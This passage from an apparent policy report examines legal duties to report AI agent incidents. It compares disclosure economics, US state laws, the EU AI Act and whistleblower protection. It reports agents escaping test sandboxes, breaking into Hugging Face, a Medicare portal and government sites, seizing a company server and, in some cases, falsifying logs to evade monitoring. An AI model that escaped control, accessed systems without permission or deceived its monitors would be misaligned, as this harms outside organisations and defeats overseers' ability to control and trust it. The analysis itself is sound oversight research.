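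The model leaves out a great deal, including insiders' influence on one another. If all five follow the lead of one respected colleague, the chance of discovery is only 5 or 10%, and the company conceals in both cases. The model also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but an executive who expects to leave before the truth comes out may risk costs that shareholders will bear. The choice is rarely between full disclosure and silence, since a company can also disclose late or in part. Some managers will disclose because they think it is right. The largest omission is the harm to outsiders. The company in the example would make the same decision whether its agents had overrun a dormant wiki or a hospital, unless the difference changed its own costs.

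### Premise 3: the harm can fall on people outside the company

An agent incident can hurt people other than the developer, so the public cannot leave the matter to the developer's shareholders. In 2026, agents entered the systems of companies and governments that had no part in the tests and had not agreed to any risk. In its letter, Public Citizen points out that the Hugging Face attack also affected a customer account at another firm, Modal Labs, and asks Congress to ensure that the public and other organisations do not bear most of the risk of developing these models.

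A sceptic can reply that, as far as anyone knows, little harm came of these incidents. That's a good reason not to panic, but near misses are evidence of what can happen, and the premise is only about what can happen. But an agent that ignores an instruction on an isolated test machine endangers nobody outside, so the case for disclosing that event has to rest on what it suggests about later, more capable models. That is a matter of judgement, and informed people disagree about it.

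Others would leave the problem to the courts. They argue that a company that has to pay for the damage its agents do will take care without a separate duty to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) lends this some support with an economic model. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. In the model, buyers then always receive compensation and can ignore the risk, so requiring disclosure makes no difference.

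The victims of agent incidents, though, often have no relationship with the developer. They cannot sue until they know whose agent it was, and outside researchers couldn't tell whose agents had left some of the traces on US government websites. A company could also go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe. Liability for agent incidents is a poor substitute for disclosure because it needs disclosure to work.

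### Premise 4: outsiders could act usefully on the evidence

An organisation that knows an agent has entered its systems can change its credentials, fix the vulnerability and look for other damage. Other developers can check whether they have the same fault, as they could after Irregular told them about its misconfigured tests. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers could also use this information, because they currently have no trusted, independent basis for judging catastrophic AI risk.

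Governments also have technical staff who can find things that developers miss. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had given models to US and UK government researchers, who found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. That testing was planned and had the companies' help, whereas an official who receives an unexpected incident report may have much less to work with.

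Some officials would not know what to do with a report. The Decoder took the accusation against Anthropic as a sign of how poorly the US government understands AI, and Services Australia was slow even to open OpenAI's email. Officials' ignorance is partly a reason to tell them more. Klonick's worry about hype also applies mainly to accounts that companies write to suit themselves, and a law that specifies what a report must contain would leave them less room to do so. Both arguments still depend on someone competent reading the reports.

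Even a competent regulator could receive more reports than it can handle. The best-known analysis of this problem comes from banking, where the law makes banks tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows how more reports can carry less information. A bank that faces a heavy fine for missing a criminal transaction protects itself by reporting less suspicious ones as well. Once the bank reports nearly everything, investigators can no longer infer from a report that a transaction looked unusual, and they have to find the suspicious ones themselves. A frontier developer with billions of agent runs could overwhelm an AI regulator in the same way, out of caution or spite.

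The evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used detailed data on inspections and reports to study how banks' reporting changed after an inspection. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. A plausible explanation is that an inspector can examine how a bank chooses what to report, while a fine for a missed case only gives the bank a reason to avoid missing cases. AI regulators would have far fewer companies to oversee than banking regulators do, but much less experience of what a serious report looks like.

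Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a reporting system begin with a short list of tightly defined harms and that officials widen it as they learn. They also want the criteria to be broad enough to catch unforeseen risks, which is hard to reconcile with a short list. Breadth matters for loss of control because the next incident may not resemble the last. One way to ease the conflict is to require a short notice for a near miss and a full report for a severe incident, though officials would still have to read the notices. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, billions of dollars over ten years, but they expect the benefits to be far larger.

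### Premise 5: voluntary disclosure is not enough

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, Fortune, 12 October 2026) makes the full case for this premise. According to the essay's description, its authors have worked inside a frontier AI company and help AI whistleblowers to speak out, so they know the subject well and also have a stake in it.

The essayists begin with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed in late September. Its four commitments include working with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and President Trump called them "morally binding". Two days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for outside evaluators. The essayists think this shows that a company's promise of openness is worth little when the company also decides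 what its staff may share. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, which they deny.

The essay then lists four of OpenAI's agent incidents and adds that the company refused to tell members of Congress about others when they asked. It also points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI systems that nobody can monitor. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company itself says is harder to monitor. The essay concludes that under self-policing a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

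Some of the incidents support that conclusion better than others. The paper stresses that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. That is true, but OpenAI went public a day after it recognised its own agents, so the earlier delay is stronger evidence of poor monitoring than of a lack of candour. The Medicare case is better evidence, because OpenAI had documented the breach and still waited four weeks to tell the agency. Google's silence after Irregular notified it matters even more for the general argument, because it shows that the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

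Anthropic is a counterexample, since it disclosed its own agents' escapes. But the public cannot learn from that disclosure what Anthropic's competitors have found, and nothing obliges Anthropic to disclose future escapes. Public Citizen's letter makes the related point that industry alliances cannot force anyone to join.

Economists have a more general reason to expect voluntary disclosure to work. If customers assume the worst about silent companies, every company with fairly good news will want to publish it. Customers will then think even less of those that remain silent, so more will publish, until only the worst company has no reason to. Polinsky and Shavell explain why this process stops early. A silent company may have found something bad, or it may not have looked, and customers can't tell which. It loses some trade by staying silent, but less than it would by publishing bad news.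 Frontier developers that announced no agent incidents in 2026 benefit from the same uncertainty.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported on 10 September that OpenAI itself had asked for mandatory incident reporting, testing protocols and independent assessment. OpenAI sent its belated email to Services Australia the same day, and one can read the request as hypocrisy. It also has a respectable explanation: a company that discloses alone takes all the embarrassment while its rivals look clean, and a duty that binds everyone removes that disadvantage.

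Compulsion isn't always enough either. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance appears low even where reporting is mandatory, for example with bad reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting works better when the people who must report share the regulator's interest in the problem or have some legal protection for coming forward.

### What a reporting duty could cost

A detailed account of how an agent broke into a system may help someone else do the same. Bommasani and colleagues would publish general information about risks, but disclose specific vulnerabilities first to the people who can fix them, as OpenAI did in July when it told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory. This works well if a fix takes days, but less well if it takes years or nobody knows of one. A government office that stores unpatched flaws would also be an attractive target. Bommasani and colleagues see little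 risk in giving governments sensitive commercial information as long as those governments can keep it secure. That is a demanding condition, given that agents got into several government systems in the past year.

Companies can also object that reports would expose trade secrets. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes courts that deferred too much to this objection and denied defendants access to the source code of software that had produced evidence against them. The paper is about civil rights, not loss of control, but the conflict is similar, and it proposes whistleblower protection as one way to counter secrecy. An incident report mostly needs to cover what the agents did, which systems they reached, when staff noticed and which safeguards failed. It doesn't need model weights or training methods. Transcripts can reveal what tasks a company trains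 its models on, which is a good reason to show them to a regulator in confidence and not publish them.

Legal liability gives companies a stronger motive to resist disclosure. A company that reports promptly and honestly is also signing a statement that its agents broke into somebody's computers. Bommasani and colleagues recall the case of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program in 1988, apparently just to count the machines on the internet. It disabled or disrupted many of them, and Morris became the first person convicted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Lawyers would have to work out whether such a law applies to a company that never intended its agent to leave a test, and they tend to advise silence in the meantime.

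Aviation has a partial solution. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for safety incidents on behalf of the regulator, and people who report can receive limited immunity from enforcement. An AI law could similarly stop a report from being used as evidence against the company that filed it. The company should still be responsible for the damage, because otherwise victims would bear the losses so that the regulator could get information.

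In the United States, a reporting duty also raises a free-speech problem because it compels a company to speak. Bommasani and colleagues write that courts are more likely to accept such duties if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. A duty to provide a timeline of an agent's actions should qualify, but a duty to declare that the company had "lost control" might not, because there is little agreement on what the phrase means.

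### Rewarding companies that do not look

The most troublesome objection is that a company can avoid a duty to disclose what it knows by keeping transcripts for a shorter time, monitoring fewer agents, or deciding not to search its old runs.

Polinsky and Shavell show exactly where this incentive comes from. Let *h* be the harm that a product is likely to cause and π(*h*) the company's profit when customers know *h*. The profit falls as the harm rises. If disclosure is mandatory, a company that investigates earns π(*h*), whatever it finds. A company that does not investigate earns π(E[*h*]), its profit when customers assume average harm. Investigating is therefore worth

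E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]).

If disclosure is voluntary, a company can hide a bad result and earn the same as any other silent company. Call the harm that customers expect from silent companies *m*. Investigating is then worth

E[max(π(*h*), π(*m*))] − π(*m*).

A company gains more from investigating if it may keep the results to itself than if it must disclose them. It can stay silent about a bad result, which limits the damage. A company that never investigates also earns less than it would under a mandatory rule, because customers suspect that some silent companies are hiding something. Companies therefore investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society.

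The invented numbers from the earlier example show the same effect. Suppose a search of old transcripts has an even chance of finding an incident. With five insiders at 5% each, a company without a reporting duty would conceal any incident it found, at an average cost of 68, so the search exposes it to an expected cost of 34. Under a duty with penalties high enough to make the company disclose, that expected cost rises to 50. A company that expects the search to bring benefits worth 40, after paying for the search itself, would therefore run the search without the duty but cancel it under the duty.

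OpenAI's costly search of its old runs uncovered the Medicare breach, and the company then had to apologise to a parliamentary committee. A developer that had never searched would have faced less public scrutiny that autumn.

There are reasons not to apply the economic result too directly to AI incidents. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure helps customers choose because companies discover and publish more good news, but people who want to know about agent incidents mostly want the bad news. On the other hand, companies in the model cannot make a product safer after learning that it is dangerous, whereas a developer that finds an incident and says nothing can still repair its safeguards. An earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994), concluded that mandatory disclosure by sellers is socially desirable, because sellers who are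 allowed to stay silent have too much incentive to gather information.

The natural remedy is to require companies to look for evidence of loss of control. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would no longer discourage companies from gathering information if a government could perfectly regulate how they gather it, but they doubt that governments know enough to do so. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for 30 minutes of exposure to flame but not for the toxicity of the smoke. An AI regulator could require developers to keep transcripts for a minimum period and monitor agents that work inside the company, and could hold them responsible for incidents they should have noticed. But it would struggle to specify good monitoring, which the companies are still working out themselves, and a developer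 could satisfy a crude rule with a monitor that catches very little. Still, a disclosure law with no duty to look for evidence would reward the developers that look least.

### Telling the government and telling the public

The argument for prompt and detailed reports applies more to governments than to the public. A regulator can receive an attack method or a transcript in confidence, order a company to fix something, warn other organisations, and notice when three developers report the same fault. Members of the public can do little with an attack method, and publishing it would also give it to criminals. Organisations whose systems an agent has entered have an even more urgent claim to the details that concern them, because they may still need to fix the vulnerability.

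Reporting only to governments also carries risks. A government can withhold the news, as Australia's did for two weeks after OpenAI's email. Officials can also use what they learn against companies for other reasons. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten protected speech. If only officials see the reports, nobody else can tell whether the officials overreacted or did nothing.

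Bommasani and colleagues often favour disclosure to the public for a more practical reason. Citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to identify harm from a technology, and governments have limited resources. These are reasons to tell the public that an incident happened, how serious it was, what caused it and when the company and the government each learned of it. They are weak reasons to publish the technical details, or to publish anything before the victims have had time to protect themselves.

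Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of 5 December 2026 is a useful contrast, although the discovery it announced involved no loss of control. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, but they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said they were moving their own systems to those standards.

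Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could explain them in public. The December weaknesses were in cryptography that people still relied on, and replacing it takes far longer than patching a server. There is therefore a good case for giving the details to the government and a warning to the public.

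The warning caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that the National Security Agency called on 2 December for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. On the same day, the agency and two other government bodies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. The joint statement three days later was partly meant to calm people. Keeping the methods secret was sensible, but the unclear messages about severity also did some damage.

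The case does little to undermine the premise that voluntary disclosure is not enough, even though both companies went to the government without waiting for a subpoena. They could report this bad news without much embarrassment, because the weaknesses were in mathematics that neither company had invented, and finding them was an achievement. A company whose agent has broken into a health portal has to report its own failure. Outsiders also cannot check the word "promptly", because the companies did not say when they made the discoveries or when they told the government. They had an understandable reason to keep the methods secret, but it is harder to see how an attacker could have used the date of the first report.

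## What developers must report, to whom and how soon

Few governments require AI companies to report what goes wrong with their models. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had such a rule for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Legislators finished these laws before Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, so the incidents of 2026 are a fair first test of the laws' wording.

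The table compares the main terms. Its sources are the text of SB 53 in AGORA (a database of AI laws), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and a comparison by METR.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
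| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally above 10²⁵ operations |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
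| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | No publication required |

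### Coverage, deadlines and contents

The state laws apply only to incidents that involve a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations (single calculations). If a frontier developer's smaller model broke into a government server, SB 53 would encourage but not require the company to report it, however capable the model was. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

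The state penalties for failing to report apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no fine under these laws for ignoring it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, California's maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, which does little to deter it from concealing an incident. The EU can impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, or 3% of turnover. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the same ceiling for the parallel duty on makers of high-risk AI systems.

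California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still deciding whether an event qualifies can argue that it hasn't discovered one. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal investigation doesn't extend the deadline. None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge counts. This matters because, over the summer, on-call staff at OpenAI saw warning signs that their leaders apparently did not understand.

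A state report can be very short. The company gives the date, explains why the event qualifies and adds "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It may amend the report later if it learns more, but doesn't have to. Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, must give the AI Office much more detail, including the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective measures. They must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. New York may move closer to the EU model, because its new office can require information after an incident.

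California's Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential portal that accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A victim or an outside researcher could presumably use it to report an incident that a developer has not disclosed. Officials must review developers' reports, but they "may" review the public's, which leaves that review optional.

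Large developers also have to send each state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California a company can choose another "reasonable schedule", but in New York the office has to agree to it. These summaries are the only regular way state officials learn about unreleased models before anyone is hurt. New York's law authorises officials to pass both the summaries and incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the California and Illinois laws mention only incident reports. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, find such limits confusing, because the omitted information is the most likely to matter for national security (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

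### What the American states count as a critical safety incident

All three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. An event qualifies if it meets any one of four criteria, but three of them require that someone was harmed.

The provision on stolen or altered models covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the theft would not be reportable under this provision unless it led to someone's death or injury.

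The next kind of reportable incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A single incident must reach the statute's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have engaged in certain listed conduct, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

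The category "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" has no minimum number of victims, but it doesn't cover property damage. If an agent escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of data without injuring anybody, neither this category nor the one on catastrophe would cover the incident.

The part on deception is the only one that can apply when nobody has been harmed. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The exception for evaluations is reasonable, since safety researchers provoke deception all the time and a state office has no use for a report on every experiment. The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to defend, because the developer has to judge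 how dangerous the behaviour is before it knows whether it must report it to anyone who could help with that judgement.

A late amendment to SB 53 limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The amendment also affected the emergency rule. All three states require a developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, that rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If an agent is about to hurt someone for the first time and has not deceived its developer, the 24-hour duty may not apply until the person has been hurt.

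### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The AI Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

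The EU threshold is much lower than California's, since a single death meets it, as does serious damage to property with no injury. It is also vaguer. DLA Piper point out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or loosely described, and that industry has complained.

This list does not include a break-in that harms nobody. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding. Under the Code of Practice, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code therefore sets a deadline for a kind of incident that the Act itself may not require anyone to report. A signatory would find it awkward to use that gap as a reason not to report. Meta has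 not signed, so its only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay", though it must show by some other adequate means that it complies.

The Commission has tried to make companies less afraid to report. It made clear, with an official template for these reports, that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That helps with the liability worries that keep companies from reporting, although a court could presumably still learn the underlying facts.

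### Applying the definitions to Hugging Face

Most of the Hugging Face attack clearly falls outside the state definition. The agents copied private code repositories, but nobody has reported that they took a frontier model's weights. Unsupervised cyberattacks are on the list of catastrophic conduct, but this one did far less than a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI lost control of the agents in any ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt.

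The case therefore depends on deception. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, found each of the conditions uncertain. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to solve the task, and nothing public then showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The attack happened during an evaluation, but ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking in a sealed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. They thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because almost any gain in a model's abilities raises that risk a little, and this incident did not come close to causing mass injury.

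In August, METR and Redwood reported that some agents had falsified their logs. Developers use logs to monitor agents, so this finding considerably strengthens the argument for deception. The remaining question is whether the event demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. One can reasonably conclude that a coordinated break-in by hundreds of agents shows a materially higher risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, but a company lawyer could also reasonably reply that breaking into a platform for hosting models is not comparable to attacking a power grid. If the event did qualify, California's deadline for reporting it was 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI recognised its agents as the intruders. Outsiders cannot use the public records law to find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt.

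Specialists disagree more openly about the EU definition. Fischer and Presta write that it arguably would not cover the attack, which caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Much depends on how a court would interpret "serious harm to property". It could count the copied code and the cleanup costs, or it could decide that property means something more tangible than access to a server.

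The AI Act also has a gap for tests, but a different one from California's. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quote, leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The exclusion could cover the prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the AI Office may still be able to apply the Act in this case. If an unreleased prototype had acted alone, a company could argue that the Act did not apply, however much damage the prototype had done. California's definition of a frontier model has no such exclusion and covers any model that has had enough training, even if no one outside the company will ever use it.

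OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all.

OpenAI also reported the German wiki incident, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv describes the omission as a failure to follow the rules but concedes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported. For now, the company first decides which incidents are serious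 enough to report, and the regulator may learn about the others by other means.

### Applying the definitions to Medicare

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a simpler case. The agent was doing an ordinary research task, so California's exception for evaluations doesn't apply. But nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. Unauthorized access by itself is not a reportable event in California, New York or Illinois.

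The EU definition doesn't clearly cover the incident either. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, which weakens any argument based on fundamental rights. The statistics portal kept working, so it is hard to argue that infrastructure was disrupted. A regulator would have to rely on the Commission's non-binding view that cybersecurity breaches count, and then show that this one was serious.

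OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. If the breach had qualified under all of these rules and the deadlines had run from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, the Code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. Even California's rule would have required a report two weeks before OpenAI's email, but to an office in California rather than to Services Australia.

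Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. The Hugging Face attack may well have met it. The Medicare breach almost certainly did not, yet that was the case in which the victim had noticed nothing and went weeks without a warning.

### Harm or near misses

Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that a law triggered by mass injury gives officials information they would have anyway. If an AI agent killed 50 people, for example, the governor of California would find out without a company report. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm followed. They would also stop treating "deception" and "loss of control" as the only grounds for reporting, because both are hard to prove and a report may be needed to establish whether they apply. Instead, companies would report events that would change the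 government's understanding of the risks, namely those that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of the company's safeguards.

That describes well what officials want to know, but it is a poor instruction to a compliance department because frontier models do unexpected things every day. A trigger based on harm has the advantage that companies, regulators and courts can usually agree on whether it has been met, for example whether someone is in hospital. It also produces few reports, so officials have time to read them, and it gives companies less reason to avoid looking for problems in their own records.

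Lawmakers could keep some of that clarity with a narrower near-miss rule that requires a report whenever a developer's agent enters someone else's computer system without permission. That rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare breach, Gemini's break-ins at three companies and the similar escapes that Anthropic disclosed. It probably would not have covered the visits to public pages of US government websites. The German wiki would be a borderline case, because anyone could edit it.

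It would also have missed the best early warning of the year. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found agents in control of an Artifactory server, but the server was the company's own, so a second trigger would be necessary for agents that seize control of the developer's own infrastructure or disable its monitoring. Even then, a report due within 72 hours might not have reached a regulator until 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. Staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission around 26 May, and a report then would have given officials about six weeks. Officials may well not have done anything useful with the time, but nobody outside OpenAI had the chance to ask why evaluations were continuing.

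The main drawback is the number of reports. OpenAI has searched billions of runs, so even a tiny rate of minor trespasses would produce more reports than a small state office could read. Arnold and Llerena would require an immediate response only for the most severe incidents and let companies report the others at regular intervals. Where a fast report would get in the way of containing an incident, they suggest a simple notice first and a thorough account after the company has resolved it. They would also let companies submit some information in anonymised and aggregated form, so that a developer that searches its records isn't worse off for finding something. But victims need to know whose agent was responsible, so anonymised reporting would work better for trends across many harmless events than for a break-in.

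Minor events can also matter when there are many of them. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes one failure at one time, when serious risks can build up as many systems interact. The criticism applies well to the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part and few of their individual steps would have looked like a disaster. SB 53 has the same weakness because its definition of catastrophe refers to a "single incident". Regular summaries of near misses would give a regulator a chance to see a pattern.

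What a report must contain matters as much as what triggers it. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders needed to know after the Hugging Face incident, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and respond, whether similar things had happened before, and what safeguards would be in place when testing resumed. OpenAI answered much of this in its August report, though it left out the prompt. The "short and plain statement" required under the present state duty would have answered almost none of it, so extending that duty to near misses without asking for more detail would mainly give officials the dates of more incidents.

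Companies' fear of incriminating themselves may be a smaller obstacle to reporting than it looks. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no legal responsibility when agents break out, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access and it is unclear who is culpable when an agent acts by itself. Victims can still sue for damages, and a prosecutor might take a different view of a company that knew its agents were escaping and kept running them. Lawmakers would give up little by adopting a rule, like the Commission's, that reports are not admissions.

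Under SB 53, a large developer can voluntarily take on a legal duty to report near misses by promising to do so in its safety framework. The law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and California can fine them up to $1 million if they break it. A developer could later drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

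### Federal law and the demands since the summer

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report an agent breakout, Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026. The three state laws fill some of that gap, but President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, but Congress could override one by passing a law. SB 53 says it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could matter for models built or adapted for the military.

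If a federal reporting rule does not pre-empt the state laws, each law lets state officials accept compliance with the federal standard in place of their own, provided the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits. These clauses address the companies' complaint about having to report the same incident several times. They also make it harder for a weak federal rule to replace the state rules unless Congress explicitly pre-empts them. In September OpenAI asked Congress to make incident reporting mandatory, but the White House accord that OpenAI's president signed later that month is voluntary.

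The legislators who wrote the country's three main reporting laws responded to its most serious agent incident without waiting for federal action. On 4 September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading developers to negotiate a joint safety pact, with third parties to verify that they kept to it (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They stressed that the pact should not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

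At a public parliamentary hearing in October, Australia pressed for answers about OpenAI's delay in warning Services Australia. American and European laws do little to address such delays, because their reporting provisions require developers to notify regulators but not the organisation whose system an agent entered. A duty to warn that organisation would be simpler to write than any definition of loss of control, and the developer would not first have to decide whether the incident was catastrophic.

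## Whistleblowing: who is protected, for saying what, and to whom

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal by 12 August 2026, but no law clearly required the company to warn Services Australia. If an engineer on that team had personally sent a warning, OpenAI's legal right to fire the engineer would have depended on the engineer's job, what the warning contained and who received it.

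Whistleblower laws forbid employers from retaliating against insiders for certain disclosures, called protected disclosures. They don't give insiders a general right to reveal what they know. Ordinary employment and contract law governs all other disclosures.

### What makes a disclosure protected

Five things determine how much protection a whistleblower has:

- the speaker, since some laws cover only employees and others include contractors, former staff or outside testers
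- the content, which may have to be a violation of law or may only have to be a serious danger
- the speaker's belief, meaning how sure they must be that the information is true
- the recipient, such as a manager, a regulator, a legislator or a journalist
- the remedy, meaning what the speaker can get from a court if the company retaliates anyway.

A claim can fail because one element is missing. For example, an employee who takes solid evidence of a real danger to a newspaper may have less protection than one who takes a weaker case to the attorney general.

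Speakers are usually required to have a "reasonable belief" in what they report. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide for legislators, explains that a belief is reasonable if someone with similar expertise in equivalent circumstances would have believed the same. Suppose an engineer sees agents scanning the company's network and reports that they have escaped from a test, but the scan was authorised. The engineer is still protected if a competent colleague looking at the same alerts would have drawn the same conclusion, but probably not if the engineer ignored a log entry showing the authorisation.

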